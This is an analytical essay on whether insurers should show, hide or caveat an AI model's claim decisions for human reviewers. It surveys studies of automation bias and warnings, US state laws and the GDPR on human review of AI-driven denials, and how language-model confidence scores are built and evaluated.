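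In the tests with people in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, prediction sets helped experts, but some were too large to be useful. The paper proposes D-CP, a method that makes the sets smaller by deferring some cases to the expert and providing sets only for the rest. D-CP combines the two approaches, withholding advice on some cases and giving a limited form of it on others.

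A company can also delay the guess until the reviewer has read the file and recorded her own decision. She can change her decision after seeing the guess. The guess cannot affect her first reading, and the record shows whether it changed the outcome. But she has to read the whole file, so most of the time saving disappears.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions before seeing the AI's prediction. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing the prediction. When they then saw an explanation of the prediction, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have been right far more often by following every prediction. People who commit to an answer first may give a good guess too little weight, which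 is the opposite of automation bias. But some reluctance to change their answer does less harm on doubtful claims, where the AI's guess is often wrong.

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) advises product teams on choosing among such measures. It defines overreliance as accepting incorrect or incomplete AI output. A team first assesses the risk by looking at the kinds of mistakes the system makes, the harm they could do, and who will use the system. Rare mistakes can be harder to spot than frequent ones. Users are at more risk if they have little experience with AI or the task, or if they already trust AI a great deal.

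The team then works towards three goals: giving users a realistic idea of what the system can do, signalling when they should check its output, and making the check easier. Hedges, highlights and "cognitive forcing functions" serve the second goal. Cognitive forcing functions are deliberate obstacles, such as a confirmation dialogue or a pause for thought. Asking an adjuster for her decision before showing her the output is a strong form of such an obstacle. None of the framework's examples hides the output altogether.

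Microsoft also cautions in the framework that many of these measures can backfire, and that an explanation can increase trust even when it is wrong. It therefore asks teams to test all of the measures with users. For an insurer, this means measuring adjusters' decisions on claims with known answers, since adjusters could like a warning that does not improve their accuracy.

### Experiments that vary the warning

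A warning improves decisions if it makes people reject more wrong guesses without rejecting as many right ones. If it makes them reject both kinds equally, it has only lowered reliance. The experiments below vary the warning, and most of the people in them saw the AI's output. None of them used insurance claims. (Whether people decide better without the guess is a separate question.)

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, each participant completed 40 more. For each one, they made a prediction, saw information from the model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Some saw a confidence score in the form "correct N times out of 10". Half of the participants had to choose without seeing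 the model's answer, and the scores affected them in much the same way as those who saw it.

As intended, participants used the model's answer more often when they saw a score above 80%. Without scores, they trusted it about equally on every case. But scores between 50% and 80% made little difference, and the kitchen claim is in that range. Insurers also tend to automate high-scoring claims, so their reviewers would rarely see the scores that had the most effect.

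Final accuracy did not improve significantly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because people and the model made errors on the same cases. Working alone, participants were right on 65% of cases and the model on 75%, and people were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. When a low score made them keep their own answer, it was no better than the model's. This matches the third row of the earlier table. But the experiment had only nine participants in each of eight conditions, so it could have missed a small improvement.

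Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied verbal hedges in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, and later papers describe their result differently. According to Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, and an impersonal version was less effective. According to Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. Only the first account describes better decisions, and it is probably more reliable because Villavicencio and colleagues adapted measures from the 2024 study for their own study.

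The best result for warnings comes from Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, who gave 272 people 40 income predictions to make, this time with a line at $80,000. Each group got different help from a model that was right on 80% of the cases:

| Help from the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the statement that the model is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
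| Prediction and a confidence score for the case | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the model's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without the model, and better than the model itself. Showing the prediction alone added only one point, so most of the benefit came with the information about individual cases. But Behzad and colleagues tested significance against the group without help. Judging by the paper's standard errors, the 3.5-point gap between the score group and the prediction-only group is of borderline significance.

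Part of this gain came from people relying on the model more overall. Those who saw scores had 35% higher odds of following the prediction than those who saw only the prediction, which helps when the model is right 80% of the time. They were also more selective, following wrong predictions less often when the score was low, but more often when it was high. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the model was overconfident on half of its mistakes.

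Working alone, Behzad's participants were almost as good as the model, whereas Zhang's were ten points behind. This may explain why scores improved decisions in Behzad's experiment but not in Zhang's, since telling people to trust their own judgment helps only if that judgment is good. Adjusters may be more like Behzad's participants on ordinary claims, but the claims a model passes to them are unusual.

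More detailed warnings did not help in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw the answers without a warning, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for individual words. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

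Participants' accuracy was 65.7% without a warning, 61.7% with a score for the whole answer, 64.6% with scores for steps and 64.8% with highlighted words. The differences were not significant. Highlighting uncertain words, the design closest to Gobrail's yellow fields, increased agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. The increase was about the same whether the model was right or wrong, so the highlighting did not make people more careful. A score for the whole answer left agreement roughly unchanged but made participants less sure of their own answers.

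More worryingly, scores for each step led participants to check outside sources less. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear display of the model's doubts let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. An adjuster might similarly study the scores beside the model's reasoning instead of reading the plumber's invoice, which would save time but skip the part of the review that catches mistakes.

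Poelitz and colleagues tested whether hedges work if they appear in the right places. They used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece, such as "the pink piece", and an AI picks one and reports what it did. The AI picked the right piece only 36% of the time. The 210 participants read the exchanges and chose whether to accept each placement or step in. For one group, the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. For another, they added the same hedges wherever the model's uncertainty was high.

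| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
| The description, with hedges on wrong placements only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |
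| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68% |

The last column follows from the other two, because a participant handled a placement correctly by accepting a right one or not accepting a wrong one. Hedging every wrong guess and no right ones clearly improved decisions. No company can do this, because it would have to know which guesses were wrong, and then it could correct them instead.

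The hedges a company could use in practice did not help. Of the 42 placements they marked, 29 (69%) were wrong, little better than marking at random, since 64% of all placements were wrong. Acceptance of the correct placements they marked fell from 87% to 49%. Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of correct placements by about 18 points and of wrong ones by 7. Neither the drop for wrong placements nor participants' reduced ability to tell correct placements from wrong ones was statistically significant. Participants were judging recordings, so their choices had no consequences.

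The other rows show that evidence can help as much as a warning. A precise description with no sign of doubt reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones almost unchanged. Showing participants the board worked about as well as perfect hedges. The insurance equivalent is to show the photograph, invoice and policy clause next to the guess so the adjuster can check it.

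Research on explanations gives this some support. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. People's confidence in their decisions and their reported reliance on the AI were nearly identical across the three groups. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people and AI systems answered questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. On the kitchen claim, such an explanation would have to mention both the staining and the split pipe, because citing only the staining would be an argument for refusal.

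## The case for automatic approvals and human-only refusals

A third position is that a company may let software approve a claim, but only a person may refuse one, however confident the model is. The kitchen claim would go to an adjuster because the model's guess is "refuse", whether its confidence is 0.64 or 0.99. If the model had returned "pay" at 0.64, the company could pay the homeowner without anyone opening the file.

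Several US states have written versions of this rule into law for health insurance. The laws mostly concern medical necessity, meaning whether a patient needs the treatment a doctor has requested. The laws in California, Indiana, Iowa, Washington and Georgia set no confidence level above which an AI system could issue a refusal without human review.

### Why a refusal is different

An insurer has a reason to look for wrong payments because it loses money on them. When it wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant bears the loss, and the insurer may never learn of the mistake unless she appeals.

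State senator Josh Becker, the main author of California's law, relied on this point. He cited data showing that US health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2% of them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*.

Appeals are more common for prior authorization. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. So of every 1,000 refusals, about 96 were at least partly reversed on appeal and 883 were never appealed. KFF also found that patients who bought their own plans on the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and insurers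 reversed 44% of the denials they reconsidered. The gap between the two reversal rates is another reason not to apply either rate to refusals that nobody appealed.

This is a problem for any system that relies on confidence scores. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 claims, patients appeal ten, and the insurer reverses five. If the insurer counts only reversed refusals as mistakes, it will record the model as right 99.5% of the time, whatever the true figure. A new model trained on those records could give its own refusals very high confidence scores. Mello and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which AI systems treat an insurer's past denials as correct and so repeat them. Payment records are also imperfect, since few people complain of being overpaid, but the insurer can audit payments and has its own money at stake.

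Legislators also argue that doctors can understand patients and take responsibility in ways software can't. In The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024), Becker says that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's medical history or needs. In Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, says that only physicians should have the power to deny care, because they have taken an oath to do no harm.

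On its own, the argument from understanding would also rule out automatic approvals, which the laws allow. A model that overlooks part of a patient's history could approve an operation she doesn't need. A better reason for treating approvals and refusals differently is that a doctor has already recommended the treatment. An automatic approval follows that doctor's judgment, while an automatic refusal overrides it without involving another clinician. This reason doesn't apply to a home insurance claim like the one for the kitchen floor, which has no equivalent of the treating doctor.

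Physicians also have practical complaints. Bindu Nayak of the Washington State Medical Association, which says it helped draft the law (WSMA, 2026), told the Washington Senate Democrats that prior authorization delays care and makes physicians spend time and money dealing with insurers. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, more than 60% of physicians worried that insurers' use of AI would increase refusals, though the survey figure doesn't show whether refusals rose. Medical practices also lose money when an insurer's software moves an office visit to a cheaper billing code (Physicians Practice, *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back*, 2026).

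At the earlier figures of $60 for a review and $5,000 for a wrong refusal, and with a reviewer who catches every mistake, having a person check refusals saves money if more than 1.2% of them are wrong. If refusals really are 99% accurate, 100 reviews cost $6,000 and prevent one $5,000 mistake, so a rule that a person must check every refusal loses a little money on the most certain ones. If a wrong refusal means a missed cancer treatment and costs $50,000, the check is worthwhile down to an error rate of 0.12%. Supporters of the rule therefore need to believe either that the harm is very large or that nobody should trust a score of 0.99 on a refusal. They have grounds for both beliefs in health insurance, but the case is much weaker for a scratched bumper.

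### What insurers gain from automation

Insurers' first reason for automating is speed. In June 2025 AHIP, the trade association for US health insurers, announced that participating insurers would issue at least 80% of electronic prior authorization approvals in real time in 2027, provided the requests included the necessary clinical documents. It added that medical professionals would continue to review requests that insurers do not approve for clinical reasons. The target covers only approvals, so an insurer could meet it while patients whose requests it refuses wait as long as before. The industry's promise therefore resembles the laws in using software to approve requests quickly and a person to review the rest.

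Cost also favours automating approvals and leaving refusals to people. Mello and colleagues consider approvals well suited to automation because insurers approve most prior authorization requests. At the Medicare Advantage refusal rate, 936 of every 1,000 requests end in approval and 64 in refusal. If a person reviewed all of them at $60 each, the insurer would pay $60,000. If software handled every approval, the insurer would pay $3,840 for people to review the 64 refusals, and automating those too would save only that $3,840. An insurer can therefore obtain most of the savings without automating any refusals, although these figures are the best case because no model would recognise every request that deserves approval.

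Insurers already use these tools widely. In the NAIC's 2024 survey, 84% of large health insurers in 16 states used AI for some operational purpose, and 56% used it for utilization management, a broad term for checking whether care is necessary and covered. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter told doctors when they had used it.

The third reason is that people are inconsistent, and it is the only one of the three that also strongly supports automating refusals. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe an experiment in which professionals at an insurance company valued the same cases separately. For each pair of claims adjusters, the researchers divided the gap between their figures by the average of the two. The median gap was 43%, while executives had expected about 10%. If two adjusters' estimates of the kitchen damage averaged $9,000, a 43% gap would mean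 that one estimated $7,065 and the other $10,935.

A model can give the same answer each time it reads the same file, so the homeowner's payment would not depend on which adjuster was free. But a consistent model can still be wrong. If it wrongly treats dark staining as proof of an old leak, it will refuse every homeowner with a stained floor, whereas inconsistent adjusters would pay some of them. The experiment also measured differences in amounts, so it doesn't show how often two adjusters would disagree about whether to pay at all.

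Still, the finding is a problem for human-only refusals. The rule gives a consistent answer to people with clear claims, but everyone else's answer depends on which reviewer picks up the file. An insurer could reduce the inconsistency by having two people review each refusal, at twice the price. On the Medicare Advantage figures, that would add another $3,840 per 1,000 requests, still far below the cost of reviewing every request once.

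### What the state laws require

The laws differ in which decisions require a person, who that person must be, and how the person must decide. The table covers six laws and a Florida bill that failed.

| Law | Which decisions need a person | Who must take part | Must the person judge independently? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care on medical necessity | A licensed physician or health professional competent in the clinical issues | Not in those words, but software may not supplant the clinician's decision | January 1, 2025 |
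| Indiana HEA 1271 | Cutting the payment on a medical claim by changing its code, on medical necessity | Any employee or contractor of the insurer | No | July 1, 2026 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | Denying, delaying or downgrading a prior authorization request on medical necessity | From 2027, for denials and downgrades, a physician or other clinician in the same or a similar field | No | July 1, 2026, with the rules on reviewers from January 1, 2027 |
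| Washington SB 5395 | Denying a prior authorization request on medical necessity | A licensed physician or health professional | Not in those words, but she must consider specified evidence | June 11, 2026 |
| Georgia SB 444 | Issuing any adverse determination after a utilization review | A qualified human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | Not in those words, but AI may not supersede the peer's judgment | January 1, 2027 |
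| Utah SB 319 | An adverse prior authorization decision | A person able to use medical judgment | Yes | January 1, 2027 |
| Florida HB 527 | Denying a claim, or part of one, or reducing payment | A qualified human professional | Yes, on one account of the bill | Failed |

*California SB 1120* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care based even "in part" on medical necessity, which is stricter than a ban on letting software decide alone. A clinician must make the determination after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. One sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for a clinician, which would include approvals if read literally. But the ban on software covers only adverse decisions, and another clause lets ordinary health plan staff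 approve requests.

The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) restricts "downcoding", in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one on the bill. An insurer may not use an automated tool as the "sole basis" for downcoding a claim on grounds of medical necessity unless an employee or contractor reviews the patient's medical record. The reviewer needs no medical licence, and the law doesn't specify how much weight the reviewer should give the software. Insurers must disclose when they use AI to make an adverse prior authorization decision, but the law doesn't require a person to make that decision.

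Indiana does more about appeals. The insurer must tell the medical provider why it downcoded a claim, allow at least 180 days to appeal, and let the provider contest similar claims in a batch. Appealing one $40 reduction may not be worth a doctor's time, but appealing 200 of them together could be. Indiana also places a matching duty on providers, who may not use AI to submit a claim unless a person has reviewed it.

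The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) lets software do the first review of a request but not serve as the sole basis for an adverse decision. From January 2027, only a clinician in the same or a similar field may deny or downgrade a request. That clinician must also be trained to treat the condition or, if a non-physician made the request, have experience managing the condition or providing the service. The clinician signs a statement of reasons, and a different clinician hears any appeal. Before January 2027, the new law does not specify who must review a request that the software would refuse.

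In Iowa, "downgrade" includes moving an urgent request to the ordinary queue. A model that sorts requests by urgency can therefore make an adverse decision without proposing a refusal. This also matters when a model withholds its output, because it still has to send the request somewhere.

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) has the plainest version of the rule that algorithms may approve requests but may not deny care on medical necessity without human review. No one in either chamber voted against it. A clinician who refuses a request must consider much the same evidence as in California. Insurers must also report each year what percentage of their denials involved AI. That figure will be hard to interpret because it could include both refusals the model proposed and refusals where it only summarised the file.

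An earlier draft of the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444* used the "sole basis" wording. The version that passed, *Senate Bill 444* (2026), instead bars any AI system from issuing a refusal to a patient until a qualified person has carried out a review in which a clinical peer (roughly, a clinician in a comparable field) participates. The change is an improvement, because an examiner can check whether a review came first more easily than what a decision rested on. But "participates" requires little of the clinical peer, who is the only person in the process whose judgment the law protects.

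Utah Legislature's *S.B. 319* has the clearest requirement for independent judgment. Its summary states that an individual reviewing an adverse decision must use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws Limiting Use of Artificial* (2026), takes this to cover the person who makes the refusal, but the summary's wording could also mean the person who reviews a refusal afterwards. On that narrower reading, the requirement would protect a patient only if she appealed, and most patients don't. The code section that the bill amends, in a copy from Counsel Stack, separately reserves many appeals on medical necessity for licensed physicians.

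Florida's failed bill was the only one of the seven that would probably have protected the homeowner with the wet kitchen. Its official summary lists workers' compensation carriers and insurers in general, as well as health maintenance organizations (Florida Senate, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, 2026). The House passed the bill 108–0 on March 5, but it died in the Senate's Rules Committee eight days later (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/HB 527*, 2026).

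The business lobby Associated Industries of Florida opposed the bill. Its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026) lists what insurers would have had to do: have a professional review each claim independently, keep fuller records, and state in every denial letter that AI was not the only factor. The brief does not estimate what this would have cost.

Mondaq (2026) lists 2025 laws in other states, namely Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas, and Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) counts seven more this year. State insurance law generally doesn't reach employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law governs those plans. The state laws may also face challenges. A December 2025 executive order calls for challenging state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and the Justice Department set up a task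 force in January to do so. As of late October, Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) described a growing patchwork of state rules with the task force in place.

#### Delay as a refusal

California, Iowa and Washington treat delay as an adverse outcome alongside denial. Their laws do not directly address whether software that approves some requests in seconds delays care when it refers doubtful ones to a person. A referral is arguably not a decision about medical necessity, and the laws give insurers time for human review. California allows up to five business days for a standard request made before or during treatment, and 72 hours if the patient faces a serious threat to her health. Washington allows three calendar days, not counting holidays, for a standard electronic request and one calendar day for an urgent one.

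These deadlines limit how many requests an insurer can refer. Suppose ten reviewers each decide 25 requests a day and the system sends them 300. The queue grows by 50 a day, and after 15 working days it holds 750 requests, or three days' work. The insurer would then start to miss Washington's standard deadline. It could hire two more reviewers or let software approve more requests, but it could not lawfully clear the queue with automatic refusals.

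### "Sole basis" and independent judgment

Suppose a doctor requests a scan for a patient with back pain. The insurer covers the scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy, and the records conflict about when it began. The model returns "refuse" with a confidence of 0.64. A reviewer sees this, glances at the first page of the record, and agrees.

A rule against AI as the sole basis would probably not prohibit this refusal, because the reviewer looked at something besides the model's guess. The rule is good at stopping a system from sending refusals with no person involved, but it requires very little of the reviewer when there is one. How often reviewers simply approve what the software proposes is a separate question, and these laws depend most on the answer.

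Under a requirement of independent judgment, the reviewer must reach the conclusion herself. It seems doubtful that she did so for this refusal, since she never worked out when the physiotherapy began. But the insurer can reply that she is experienced and agreed with the model because it was right. An examiner who has only the final decision can't tell whether she agreed for that reason or simply deferred to the model.

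Rules about evidence fall between the two. California and Washington require the reviewer to consider the patient's history and circumstances, so an examiner could at least ask whether the reviewer opened the relevant pages. Two similar Pennsylvania bills go further. According to Mondaq, they would require a healthcare provider to review the records, document the assessment, and use judgment independent of AI recommendations for any adverse decision. The House version had stalled by May, when legislators tabled it. Oklahoma's bill would require a qualified professional to review each decision but wouldn't stop that person from simply relying on the software's output.

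Withholding the AI's guess would make it much easier to prove that the reviewer decided independently. If she never saw the word "refuse", she cannot have copied it, and the insurer doesn't need to show what she was thinking. An insurer that prefers to show its guesses could test independence on a sample of doubtful requests, sending the same kind to some reviewers with the guess and to others without it. If reviewers refused 95% of them when they saw "refuse" and 70% when they saw no guess, the guess would account for the 25-point difference. The extra refusals might still be right, but the insurer could hardly call them independent.

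### Europe and the commissioners' bulletin

European Union law starts from how a decision is made, not whether it is an approval or a refusal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It covers every kind of insurance, so a European homeowner could rely on it if software alone refused her kitchen claim.

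The exceptions are broad. A company may automate such a decision if the contract makes this necessary, if the person gives explicit consent, or if a national or EU law allows it with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the company must let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. So a human may get involved only after the refusal and only if she asks, which is a weakness when so few people challenge refusals. The American laws require human involvement before the refusal. The GDPR is stricter for health data, where an automated decision generally needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

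The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed a gap in Article 22, where "solely" could otherwise be as easy to satisfy as "sole basis". In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The same reasoning might apply to an insurer whose adjusters nearly always follow a vendor's "refuse" score. No claims case has settled this, and a score from the insurer's own model differs from one that a separate company supplies.

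The EU's AI Act adds little on insurance claims. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and public authorities' decisions on benefits and healthcare services, but it does not name the handling of private insurance claims. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires human oversight, including measures that help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. This requirement is closer to a warning than to withholding, because the overseer still sees the output.

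In the United States, the NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023 covers all kinds of insurance, including home claims, so it applies more broadly than the state laws. It is less strict, however, and does not require a person to make the decision to refuse a claim. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI, with stricter controls where a system could do consumers more harm. One factor they should consider is how much people take part in the final decision. The bulletin is guidance on existing insurance law and takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues it.

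### What the reviewer may see

None of the six laws in the table requires insurers to hide the model's guess from the reviewer, so a reviewer in any of the six states could see "refuse" before opening the file. Georgia's law expressly allows AI to participate in decision-making.

Some legislation even seems to expect the reviewer to see the AI's recommendation. Alabama's 2026 law lets AI supply recommendations and requires a clinician to evaluate them in light of the patient's circumstances, according to Mondaq. Florida's bill would have required the professional to confirm any AI recommendation before the final decision, according to Associated Industries of Florida. A reviewer can't confirm a recommendation she hasn't seen, so an insurer that withheld the AI's guesses might have had to reveal them after she had decided, just to complete the paperwork.

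Louisiana came closest to a rule on what a later reviewer may use. Its Senate Bill 246 would have banned AI from any further review of a refusal that had involved AI, and would have let the patient see the documents about the system's role, according to the Louisiana Legislature's digest. The ban would have kept a second model's opinion out of the appeal, but the first model's recommendation could still have been in the file. The Senate withdrew the bill on May 28, 2026, the National Law Review reports.

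Mello and colleagues would combine the directional rule with withholding. They want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses harder ones without seeing an AI summary or a recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save less time. Withholding the summary as well as the guess would prevent the leak described earlier for the kitchen claim.

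Even when the software's guess is hidden, a reviewer can infer it from which cases she receives, just as she can infer that a model was unsure. Suppose software approves 800 of 1,000 requests and would refuse the other 200. If only those 200 go to a reviewer, she can infer that the software would have refused all of them.

The insurer could weaken this signal by also sending her the approvals the model was least sure of. If there were 100 of those, her queue would hold 300 requests, a third of which the model would have approved. At $60 each, the extra reviews would cost $6,000, but some would be worth paying for anyway. With the payment threshold of 0.86 from the earlier example, an approval scored at 0.70 is cheaper to review than to automate. A company that does only what the state laws require and ignores its confidence scores would approve that request automatically, and its reviewers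 could infer that the model would have refused every request they saw.

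## Whether models can tell which claims they will get wrong

Suppose the model returns "refuse" on the kitchen claim at 0.97 instead of 0.64, and the pipe did burst. A company with a threshold of 0.90 sends the refusal letter without a review. A company that shows the model's guesses to an adjuster shows "refuse" with no warning. Withholding and warning both fail because they depend on the model's mistakes having low scores. How often mistakes get low scores depends partly on how the company obtains the score.

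### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. None of these numbers is the probability that the whole answer is right. The cheapest way to get a single score is to multiply the probabilities of the answer's N tokens and take the Nth root:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is the cube root of their product, 0.36, which is about 0.71. Without the root, long answers would score lower just for being long. But the score reflects uncertainty about wording as well as substance. If a model splits its probability between "refuse" and "decline", the answer scores lower even though both words express the same decision.

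A company can also prompt the model to output a probability that its answer is correct, or make a separate call to the same model or another one to evaluate the answer. Both methods work with any model, including those the company can access only over the internet.

Another option is to run the model on the same claim several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten runs return "refuse", the score is 0.7. This takes ten runs instead of one, and it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

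The last method is to train a small classifier on the model's internal state, the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) uses 2,304 of these numbers, recorded at the last token of the answer. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability. Developers choose the weights by fitting the classifier to past answers they have marked right or wrong, without changing the language model.

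Vendors of commercial models usually hide the models' internal state. For those models, Alves and Vermeersch tested "metamodels", classifiers that read only the source text, the question and the answer. Metamodels and classifiers that read the internal state both need past claims with known correct answers, as learning to defer does.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose a model's guesses are right on 800 of 1,000 claims, and the company gives every claim a score of 0.80. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the guesses scored 0.80 are right, but they don't help the company separate the right guesses from the wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.80 or lower, the company automates all 1,000 claims and makes 200 mistakes, and with a higher threshold it sends them all to a person.

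Suppose a different score gives half the claims 0.95 and the other half 0.65, and both figures match how often the model is right. This score is just as well calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.90 the company can automate 500 claims with 25 mistakes. The reviewers receive the other 500 claims, including 175 of the 200 wrong guesses.

The two scores differ in how well they rank right guesses above wrong ones, which is usually measured by ROC-AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right guess scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the constant score, 0.73 for the score with two levels, and 1 for a score that separates right guesses from wrong ones perfectly.

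Poor calibration is easier to fix. If a score put every right guess at 0.40 and every wrong one at 0.30, the scores would be inaccurate as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.35 would separate the right guesses from the wrong ones perfectly. The company could convert the scores into accurate probabilities by fitting a curve to past results. Platt scaling, a common way to do this, changes the numbers but keeps the claims in the same order, so it can't improve a score that ranks claims badly.

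The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), covers both qualities. When the company groups claims by score, it splits approximately into

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group is from the overall average. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and at 80% it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The constant score has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.16. The score with two levels has a resolution of 0.15², or 0.0225, which brings its Brier score down to 0.1375. (Lower is better.)

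Calibration can look good even when every answer is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. They add that in many applications it may be better to withhold such answers, particularly from users who disregard low-confidence warnings. This supports withholding, but they mention it only in passing and did not test it.

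### A trained score that automates 62% of answers

Alves and Vermeersch compared these methods by how much work each could safely automate. They gave 10,705 test questions to Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with two billion parameters. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in an accompanying passage. The rest came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The model answered 81% of the questions correctly.

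For each score, they found the threshold at which accepted answers were at least 95% accurate, and measured what share of all answers passed it. They repeated this on six other question sets that the classifiers had not been trained on. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the score and the actual accuracy.

| Score | Ranking ability (ROC-AUC) | Calibration error | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy on new question sets |
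|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal states | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Best metamodel (text only) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Ready-made yes-or-no model | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Model's own stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The three scores with the smallest calibration error allow almost no automation. The model's stated confidence is close to random at separating right answers from wrong ones. It took only eight different values across all the answers, most of them near the average accuracy, so it behaves much like the constant score of 0.80. The classifier on internal states had a large calibration error because its scores were too low, but Platt scaling cut that error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the ranking.

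The token score depends on which tokens the company includes. Its ranking ability was 0.80 when Alves and Vermeersch averaged only the short answer's tokens, but 0.64 when they also included the longer explanation and formatting around it. An insurer whose model writes a paragraph of reasons before "refuse" would need to score the decision separately from the reasons.

Out of 1,000 answers, using the best score would automate about 621, of which 31 would be wrong. Of the 379 sent to a person, 43% would be wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. In the wildlife experiment described earlier, a wrong guess did about 1.7 times as much harm as a right guess did good. If that ratio held here, showing reviewers every guess in this queue would do more harm than good, which strengthens the case for withholding them. With the best metamodel, only 24% of the queue would be wrong, and showing the guesses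 would help. The guesses left for reviewers become less useful as a score gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nobody has measured the ratio of harm to benefit for adjusters, though.

Performance dropped on the new question sets, where the language model got only 65% of the answers right. With a threshold of 0.5, 12% of the answers that the classifier on internal states let through were wrong, up from 5% on the familiar questions. Choosing a new threshold restored 95% accuracy but cut coverage to 20.7%. That result is a best case, because Alves and Vermeersch chose the new threshold on the same answers they tested it on. Still, no other method automated more than 0.4%.

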